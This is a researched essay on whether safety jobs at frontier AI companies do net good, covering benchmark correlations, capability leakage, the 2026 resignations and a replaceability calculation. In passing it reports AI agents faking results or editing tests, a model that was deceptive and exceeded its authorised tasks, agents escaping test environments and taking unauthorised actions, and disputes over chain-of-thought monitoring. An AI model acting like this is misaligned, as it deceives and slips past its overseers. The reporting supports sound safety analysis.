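In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether models that rank higher in general capability also rank higher on individual safety benchmarks. To measure capability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the scale that best captures the differences between the models. This scale accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.

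In the table below, 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to look less safe. The researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability tests' average correlation with one another was 67.5 per cent.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
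| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions (also used in research on supervision) | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
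| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Small differences in a measure can change the result greatly. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a second measure, which removes the direct effect of accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. A company could use the Brier score to present a larger model as better calibrated when it was merely right more often.

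The study is good evidence that about half the benchmarks could mislead people about safety progress. But it compared finished models and did not test how any particular safety method affected them, so it isn't evidence that safety research raises capabilities.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is worthless. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case safety researchers need to work less on truthfulness. A low or negative correlation may reflect how a test works. On WMDP, for example, models score lower when they answer more questions about dangerous subjects correctly, so a model that gets better at biology will score worse.

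The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the correlations have probably changed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) described newer models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If so, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks may no longer get worse with capability. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate the author's informed opinion and do not come from repeating the study.

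Ren and colleagues also criticised what they called "safety by association", treating a project as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Some apparent cases of leakage are capabilities papers that look like safety work only because a safety researcher's name is on them, and including them inflates the count.

### Making agents reliable enough to do AI research

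The most important possible case is still developing. AI companies now use agents for a large part of their research, and agents that cheat, guess or hide failures are much less useful for this work. A safety team that fixes these faults may therefore help its company build more capable models faster.

A small improvement in reliability can greatly increase the number of long tasks an agent completes. Suppose a research task has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete about 60 per cent of such tasks, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time will complete about 90 per cent. Honesty also helps, because if an agent reliably admits when an experiment has failed, a researcher can spend less time checking its work and give it more to do.

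Companies already rely heavily on such agents. *Alignment is not solved* says Claude took over much of the work of Anthropic's alignment researchers during 2025. At the start of the year people wrote most of the research code, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments, read most of the transcripts and looked for faults in other models. These skills are not specific to alignment. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. An agent's workday may produce less than a person's, so this does not mean that research was going four times as fast.

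Two short essays argue that alignment work advances AI capabilities. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* points out that the quality of research is hard to judge and that an AI could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Anyone who wants an automated researcher has to solve that problem, and alignment researchers are working on it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers plans to make AI better at the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs most. Agents are poor at messy conceptual questions and unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The essay's author worries that these weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research, so that fixing them for one would also fix them for the other.

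*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research, partly because investors will pay to automate capabilities research sooner. This is a personal forecast and could easily be wrong, but it fits Bowkis and colleagues' point that alignment has more tasks whose results are hard to check.

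This evidence makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported faster research and better-behaved agents, but neither seems to have published how much of the speedup came from the better behaviour. Better programming, longer memory and more computing power could explain much of the recent progress. A useful experiment would give researchers two versions of the same agent, one with a safety team's training and one without, then compare how much work the researchers finished and how long they spent checking it.

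It is also unclear how much of the work depends on safety teams. An engineer who wants an agent to train models overnight has a strong reason to stop it from faking the results. If capabilities teams would have fixed the problem within a month, the safety team sped up progress by at most a month. This defence is stronger for obvious faults, such as an agent editing a test so that a broken program passes, than for subtle ones that a busy team might miss.

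### Safety work that costs performance or has no known use in capabilities

Some safety measures make a model less useful, at least by ordinary standards. InstructGPT, for example, initially scored lower on standard tests. *Safetywashing* reports that among 63 vision models specially trained against images that an attacker has subtly altered, those that resisted the attacks better tended to be less accurate on ordinary images (a correlation of −41.8 per cent). Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology can also make it worse at answering legitimate questions.

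OpenAI ran into a similar trade-off when it tried to make mathematical reasoning easier to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* describes a method in which one model, the prover, writes solutions and another, the verifier, tries to tell which are correct. Some provers try to fool the verifier. When OpenAI trained a model only to be correct, its solutions were accurate but so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging them. The new method produced much clearer solutions that were still highly accurate, but it had to balance clarity against accuracy. This trade-off is the opposite of Lightman's "negative alignment tax", although both projects were at OpenAI and used school mathematics.

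Other work has little visible effect on capabilities in either direction. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found methods for correcting faults in small language models, and Anthropic reported that these methods improved safety scores while preserving the models' general abilities. The best method for correcting deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations. The methods themselves apparently did not advance capabilities, though the agents that found them could help capabilities research, as the previous section explained.

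The record also includes much of the work described earlier in this report. Nobody seems to have built a more capable model using the discovery that activation oracles miss their own faults or METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring software. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies do not publish everything they use and a finding can influence an engineer who never cites it. But critics rarely offer examples from this kind of research, even though there is a great deal of it.

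### Staff who worked on both

Skills have passed between safety and capabilities work through people as well as through papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, later led work on GPT-3 and then helped found Anthropic. John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, led the team that built ChatGPT. Christiano's critic believed safety had been one of Schulman's motives too.

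Safety and capabilities work can have little separation within a company. In its credits for o1, OpenAI named eight safety leads, and four of them (Boaz Barak, Eric Wallace, Saachi Jain and Tejal Patwardhan) are also credited as contributors to the model's reasoning research. The credits don't describe those contributions, and some may have been safety work. Still, it is hard to see how a safety lead who helped develop the model's reasoning could have kept their knowledge of safety and capabilities separate.

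Some people have moved the other way or stayed in safety. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic. Jonathan Uesato, who led an early comparison of process and outcome supervision, appears in the o1 credits under tests for dangerous capabilities. A few well-known careers can't show which direction is more common.

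Christiano thought that people who cared about safety had sped up AI mainly by deliberately building larger models, above all GPT-3, and not as a side effect of safety research. That distinction is fair, but someone who joins a company to work on safety may still become convinced that studying it requires larger models, and end up building them.

### How far the cases support the claim about company employees

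*What just happened?* takes the strongest view of this history. It argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing frontier AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies pursue AGI "under the banner of safety". In its view, this has made the distinction between alignment and capabilities research nearly meaningless.

RLHF supports part of this, especially as it applies to employees. The 2017 paper was public, but publication alone did not quickly lead to a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety staff spent years making the method work on language models, building the software and preparing it for products. Outsiders had no access to GPT-3's training and no product to put the method into. If the same researchers had worked at a university, companies could still have used their ideas, but probably later.

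The other cases add little to the charge. MathGen set out to improve reasoning, so its work on process supervision is at least as good an example of capabilities research helping alignment as of alignment research helping capabilities. Outside designers learned of the findings about induction heads from published research. *Safetywashing* shows a problem with measurement but doesn't identify anyone who sped up AI. Company safety staff do work on reliable agents, but no one has measured how much that work contributes to capabilities.

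In about ten years, there is one well-documented case of a company safety team making a large difference to a product, and its disputed effect on the arrival of AGI is only days or weeks by the estimates above. This is too little evidence to show that a typical safety employee does net harm, but enough to reject the claim that safety work stays separate from capabilities work. The closest equivalent to OpenAI's RLHF team today is a team that trains agents to do trustworthy research. An applicant to such a team has far more reason to worry about this history than someone who will test finished models for deception.

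## Can safety staff change what their company does?

Safety staff can change how their company trains a model, and sometimes whether it releases one. There is much less evidence that they can make the company slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause or delay some training in 2026, but by then AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and staff, politicians and the press were demanding action. Several researchers resigned that year, mostly objecting to the race between companies, to secrecy or to weak oversight. None of the seven discussed below appears to have left because safety work was making AI more capable.

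### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety was becoming an advantage in hiring, when some experienced AI researchers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million. A company that wants to keep such people has a commercial reason to listen to its safety staff, or at least to appear to.

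In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details and compared them with the idealistic people whom Meta, Google and Twitter had hired to build safeguards into their products. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI later told its critics it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial.

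### Who left in 2026, and why

Seven people from three companies gave public reasons for leaving in 2026.

| Person | Company | Job | Went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | February |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, previously OpenAI | Pre-training research | Early September |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Safety research | 11 September |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | AGI safety research | 12 September |
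| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment research | Mid-September |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | Early October |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Led a research infrastructure team | 26 November |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* treated Sharma's resignation as a sign that commercial pressure was wearing down Anthropic's principles. The resignation letter is vaguer. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, for himself and society as well as for the company. He had written an internal document on accountability that might have explained more, but a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing it. The letter is therefore weak evidence for any specific charge against Anthropic. Sharma also listed his achievements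 over two years, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into production, which is fairly good evidence that a safety researcher there could get a safeguard into a product.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resignation post of Coxon, who had spent about three years on pre-training, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Since he did not work on safety, his experience is weak evidence of how much influence a safety researcher has.

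Benton, who worked on safety, argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on it, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, and independent checks on whether companies met them. He went to METR to work on such checks.

Engels also joined METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind but saw "a terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, according to The Indian Express (2026). He wanted AI development to slow down so that researchers could find out how aligned current systems are. At METR he planned to continue doing alignment research, studying where misalignment comes from in training.

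Chughtai, who had earlier written the essay on the case for joining a company safety team, gave similar reasons. He said that capabilities were improving faster than anyone's understanding of how to make AI want what people want. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that he called on companies to be more open and to agree on a safer pace. In his next job, he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks.

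Robinson had led the team that wrote OpenAI's public documents on its models and their risks. He objected to what he called the company's "trial and error" way of working, because the consequences of an error were becoming more serious as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

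Zarkesh, who had trained Claude to use computers before leading the infrastructure team, came closest to saying that the work itself did harm. Zarkesh no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argued that the company had sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers models to imitate, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. But Zarkesh was criticizing the company's capabilities work, and had done some of that work.

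The other five all worked on safety, and they broadly complained that safety work was not enough. Three of them took other jobs concerned with AI risk. This suggests that they still thought the work worth doing, and supports the case for outside organisations more than the case against safety research.

Coxon's resignation attracted by far the most attention, but Benton, Engels and Zarkesh had already left by about the end of August. Benton had intended to explain his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to write sooner.

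### Why resignation letters are a selected sample

People who leave a safety team for better pay, or because the work was dull, seldom write an open letter about it, and those who are satisfied with their influence have no resignation to write about. Journalists then choose which letters to cover, and a warning about human extinction makes a better story than a friendly goodbye. The five safety staff in the table are little more than 1 per cent of the 373 that Glass.ai counted at four companies in March, and the companies said that count was too low.

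Safety staff who stay at a company have salaries, shares and friendships to lose, so their silence is not good evidence that they are content. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An anonymous survey of everyone who joined a company's safety team in a particular year, including those who left quietly, would help, but no company seems to have published one.

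The letters are more useful as testimony about particular facts, especially if current staff confirm those facts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Nolan thought this agreement from current staff set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

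### Bengio's open letter

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies.

Bengio said he was not judging people who stayed. He acknowledged that employees have access to information and resources, and that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and competitors. Each American company believes that only it would use powerful AI responsibly, and many people in the industry fear that China will build it first. Bengio rejected both as reasons to continue because he thought that no company was ready to build such systems safely, and nor was the United States or China. He also did not expect governments to regulate them in time.

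He drew a comparison with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, in his view, neither side would leave the race first. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part as safe as they could.

Bengio was also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero. He told readers that it had new government money and needed people like them. His advice may still be right, but he stood to gain if they took it.

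Even if safety staff aren't slowing the race enough, his argument doesn't show that they should leave, because the race might continue with less safety work. Leaving helps if the company loses more capabilities work than safety work, if it alarms the public into acting, or if the person does something more useful elsewhere. The first condition plainly holds for a pre-training researcher like Coxon, but it is much less clear that it holds for someone who tests models for deception.

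Bengio said in November that even the companies' safety staff "in some ways, are contributing" to the dangerous race (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He did not explain how, so it is unclear whether he meant that their research improves the models, that it makes the companies look responsible, or both.

### The case for staying

No researcher at a frontier company seems to have published a direct reply to Bengio. Hubinger and Marks had already shown one possible answer in September, when they confirmed the dangers in public and kept their jobs. Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that nudge it towards better behaviour. Both men could describe Anthropic's position with more authority than most outsiders.

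At a Stanford event in November, Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to leave and might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Staying to do safety research would have meant changing jobs inside the company, since he had worked on pre-training.

The blogger Scott Alexander supported a worldwide pause but objected to campaigners who concentrated on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works. He also thought the two positions differed less in practice than they appeared to. His rule is easy to apply to people who train larger models. Applying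 it to safety staff assumes that they are helping to build the dangerous system rather than making it less dangerous, which is the point in dispute.

Public resignations had some effect. A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. In November a group of American charities and campaigners sued five AI companies to stop them developing new models. Their complaint mentions staff who resigned in protest, including Robinson, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. But each person can resign in protest only once, and the effect may fade. Robinson admitted that announcing a resignation from an AI company had become something of a cliché.

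### GPT-6.1 Astra and the monitoring dispute

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case in which safety work affected a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

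Without the tests, OpenAI might not have known how bad the problem was, so its safety staff deserve some of the credit. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised. The company was also under intense scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a second incident with a newly released model could have been disastrous. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short.

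A better test of safety staff's influence is a fault that customers are unlikely to notice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The two cases fit the idea that safety staff have the most influence when a danger is also bad for business, but two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the faults in GPT-6.1 may simply have been more serious.

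The three researchers OpenAI fired had been working on this monitoring problem. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought. By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposed agreement between companies not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

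A junior academic could hardly have got such a hearing. OpenAI's research leaders later said they agreed that keeping models monitorable would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But by then the company had dismissed all three researchers after investigating a suspected leak about its model designs, according to Hindustan Times. The researchers denied sharing confidential information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost three of the people best placed to hold it to the position its leaders had endorsed.

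### The training pauses

OpenAI paused training at least twice. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

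A failure of containment best explains the second pause. Safety staff may have argued for the pause, and their monitoring may have made it possible, but even a company with no alignment researchers would have had good reason to stop and find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier taken steps to pause training, which Nolan attributed partly to a staff letter in July and partly to incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests.

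These pauses did not stop OpenAI from starting its next large training run. It told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after the first announcement, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. This may not have broken its promise, because the August pause covered only some reinforcement learning and a new model starts with pre-training. But a pause that doesn't delay the next large training run does little to slow the pace that Benton and Chughtai objected to.

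Anthropic seems to have gone further. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next frontier pre-training run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, and letting outside evaluators into the company. Delaying a large training run gives competitors time to catch up, so these concessions are more convincing than an essay or an open letter.

Staff pressure probably played a part. After Coxon resigned, employees at several AI companies urged top executives to pause development, six people told the New York Times (republished by The Irish Times). Coxon later said that companies talk about slowing down only to "appease their employees so they don't have mass exodus". He meant this as criticism, but if he is right about the motive, employees have real power. Wiblin likewise argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff who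 come to see their employer as the villain.

Safety researchers have only a small share of the power that employees get from being able to quit together. A company that wants to release its next model on time can manage for a while without some of its interpretability team, but not without the engineers who train the model. The threat of mass resignation therefore depends largely on whether capabilities staff share the safety team's worries. Safety staff can help persuade them, which may be the best argument for everyday contact between the two groups.

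Governments can force companies to suspend or delay AI models without persuading anybody. In early summer 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about what it could do. Fortune (2026) described a chaotic policy with few rules or explanations, but it had an immediate effect on both companies' products.

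### Organising across companies

One reason employees give for not acting alone is that a rival would take advantage. Staff at different companies have tried to avoid this problem by acting together, with mixed results.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes their argument that the government was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in, a tactic that would work only if employees did not know where their counterparts stood. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used in fully autonomous weapons and lost its contract. On that issue at least, the letter failed to keep the companies together. OpenAI later agreed to a contract that permits this use, according to the Center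 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, attracted much more support. Its signatories called for tools to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development, with international coordination. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) and later passed 1,300.

Company leaders signed the statement alongside their staff. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, its chief research officer and Jain, and Anthropic's included Amodei and several of his co-founders, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic also formally endorsed it. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Executives also gave up little by signing, since they were asking for the means to slow down without promising to do so.

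Coxon's resignation made the demands more urgent. Employees from several companies talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners about what to do. Some formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. When Amodei published his essay that weekend, Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with it, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, backed the effort.

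Several obstacles to an agreement among companies to slow down remained. Two people told the New York Times that companies feared such an agreement could break competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and strong Chinese models made it riskier for American companies to wait. Safety staff can do little about any of these obstacles.

By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with five proposals for legislation, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. OpenAI had disclosed how well its successive base models predict text, measured by their "perplexity", and suggested that this could help the industry agree on a pace. Companies usually guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh saw the disclosure as a gesture of good faith, but also noted that OpenAI might expect a limit based on perplexity to suit it better than its rivals. It is impossible to say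 how much safety staff had to do with the disclosure without knowing who inside OpenAI pushed for it.

Staff also cannot influence decisions they don't know about. Wiblin describes how Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary, with the approval of one federal court, could order a company to stop training a dangerous model, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after fierce public criticism, though Wiblin thought the revision would still not let individual states halt training. He complained that the secrecy had made it very hard for anyone, inside or outside the company, to object earlier.

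### How a job can change what people believe

Zarkesh's letter describes how employees can lose their independence of judgement. They start with the reasonable belief that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead is good for the world, and a compromise on safety that keeps it ahead is easier to justify. But this argument works only as long as the rivals are worse. Employees therefore have a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because a kinder view of it would make their own work harder to defend.

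Zarkesh believes this happened to the company as well as to individuals. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally in certain circumstances. Other explanations are possible, including a sincere change of mind as competitors advanced. But someone who joined under the first policy could have ended up working under the last without ever deliberately choosing to.

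Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after resigning. Bengio described something similar in his own career at a university. He loved his research, so for years he avoided the thought that it could do harm. Working for a company therefore isn't the only cause, and a professor who moves from one frontier topic to another may be just as prone to it.

Owning shares also gives employees a financial reason to believe that their company's success will be good for everyone. CBS News noted that Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees millionaires. Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but kept them, explaining that he liked money. But he still criticised OpenAI in public, and he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested.

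Working at an AI company can also make people more worried. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that Robinson was somewhat sceptical about catastrophic risk when he joined OpenAI in 2023, but could no longer rule it out three years later. The article suggests he may have partly absorbed his colleagues' assumptions. That is possible, but he had also seen how the company handled its models.

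Given Marks's remark about senior staff, a company job probably doesn't simply lull people into thinking AI is safe, though some senior employees may have been more worried to begin with. The job seems more likely to affect how people judge their own work. Benton's former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building but continued, partly because they thought someone worse would replace them. A safety researcher could understand the danger accurately for years and still become steadily less able to ask whether the job was helping.

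People who leave are biased too. They have to justify a decision for which they gave up a lot, and they often have new friends who approve of it. In the three months after resigning, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Those conversations may have corrected some of Anthropic's assumptions, but they could also have replaced them with other people's.

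## How can a researcher weigh a particular job offer?

An offer from a company's safety team is worth accepting if the researcher would do more good there than in the best job open to them elsewhere. This depends heavily on who, if anyone, would take the post instead, and candidates seldom know that. 80,000 Hours thinks that some safety jobs at frontier AI companies are among the best ways to reduce AI risk, but it warns readers away from most other jobs at these companies. Candidates also need to know how the company uses the team's work, and what they would lose if they left and criticised the company.

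### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours believes that a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some jobs at these companies could be extremely harmful.

80,000 Hours favours technical safety research and engineering, some governance work, designing and carrying out a company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security. These jobs deal with specific dangers, so they can do good even if the company as a whole makes the world less safe. For example, protecting a powerful model from thieves is probably useful whoever owns it. 80,000 Hours also guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up AI, but calls the question very controversial.

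It advises against jobs that mainly make models more powerful or the company more successful. These include capabilities research, product, marketing, communications, fundraising, sales and most operations work. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company succeed.

A post-training job is no longer a safe choice for someone who wants to avoid speeding up AI, because companies have used reinforcement learning in post-training to produce much better reasoning models. 80,000 Hours describes post-training as less likely than building larger models to bring transformative AI closer, but that advice predates these advances.

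Some people consider taking a capabilities job to prepare for safety work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that this does little harm, because about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thought the experience could be worth much more than that to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, and it suggests looking for the same experience elsewhere first.

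80,000 Hours published its advice in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024, after OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman and several senior safety staff had resigned. Two earlier versions, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* and *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, said that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk, while the current version says "some roles". The earlier versions also listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage of joining. 80,000 Hours now treats influence over a company's decisions as a possible bonus but a poor main reason to take a job, which fits the mixed record of safety staff in 2026.

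It recommends three precautions for people who accept. They should keep friends and professional contacts outside the company, so that their social circle doesn't depend on its success. They should notice if their job changes into something they would not have accepted. And they should stay financially and psychologically ready to quit.

80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

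80,000 Hours (2026) has since given more urgent advice. In October, it told staff at AI companies to check whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or make it less dangerous, and to move immediately if it was not. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

Rodriguez thinks that if AI research speeds up as much as some experts expect, the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. For anyone who agrees, this weakens the case for joining a frontier company to gain skills and contacts for later use, and the value of an offer depends almost entirely on the work they would do in the first year.

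### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not taken the job. People sometimes defend taking a harmful job by arguing that the company would otherwise hire somebody else. 80,000 Hours finds this defence weak. Companies try to hire the best person for the job, so the runner-up would probably do less of the harmful work. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of skilled people, in which case a new recruit adds to the amount of work they can do. Many people would also say that it is wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would do it otherwise.

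The same idea limits the credit that a safety researcher can claim to the difference between them and the runner-up.

80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is too hard to model to be an important factor in most decisions. The exact result of such a calculation doesn't deserve much confidence, but a candidate who tries one can learn which facts are worth finding out.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a candidate for a company safety post would do 10 units of good through safety work and 4 units of harm through leakage. The runner-up would do 7 units of good and the same 4 units of harm. The candidate also has an offer from a nonprofit, where they would add a net 5 units of good after allowing for leakage and for whoever else might take that job.

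If the runner-up would fill the company post, the candidate adds (10 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 3 by taking it, and should choose the nonprofit. If the post would stay empty, the candidate adds 10 − 4 = 6, and should choose the company.

| If the candidate declines | What accepting the company post adds | Compared with the nonprofit post |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who does 9 units of good takes it | 1 | 4 worse |
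| Someone who does 7 units of good takes it | 3 | 2 worse |
| Nobody takes it | 6 | 1 better |
| Someone who does 2 units of good takes it | 8 | 3 better |

In the last row, the replacement would do 4 units of harm and only 2 of good, so the candidate does more good by keeping that person out of the job than by filling a post that would otherwise stay empty.

The candidate will usually be unsure whether the post would be filled if they declined it. If *p* is the probability that the runner-up would take it, accepting adds 6 − 3*p* units. This exceeds 5, making the company job better, only when *p* is below one third, which means the post has a more than two-in-three chance of staying empty. If the company would take six months to find the runner-up for a two-year post, the candidate would add 6 units for a quarter of the time and 3 units for the rest, an average of 3.75, which is still below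 5.

Leakage doesn't affect the answer if the runner-up would take the post and leak just as much. Accepting adds 3 units whether they would each do 1 unit of harm or 8. If the post would stay empty, however, accepting adds 9 units with low leakage and only 2 with high leakage. The argument over whether safety work speeds up AI therefore matters most for posts that would otherwise stay empty, including new posts that a company creates for a particular person.

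In practice, the candidate and the runner-up are unlikely to have the same leakage. A better engineer may build tools that capabilities teams find more useful. If the candidate's leakage were 6 and the runner-up's still 4, accepting the job would add only 1. If the candidate chose projects carefully and reduced their own leakage to 2, accepting would add 5, the same as at the nonprofit.

The comparison depends most on what would happen to the post if the candidate declined. This is hard to find out because the company rarely tells candidates about the runner-up and may not know how good that person would be. Candidates may also overestimate how much better they are than other applicants.

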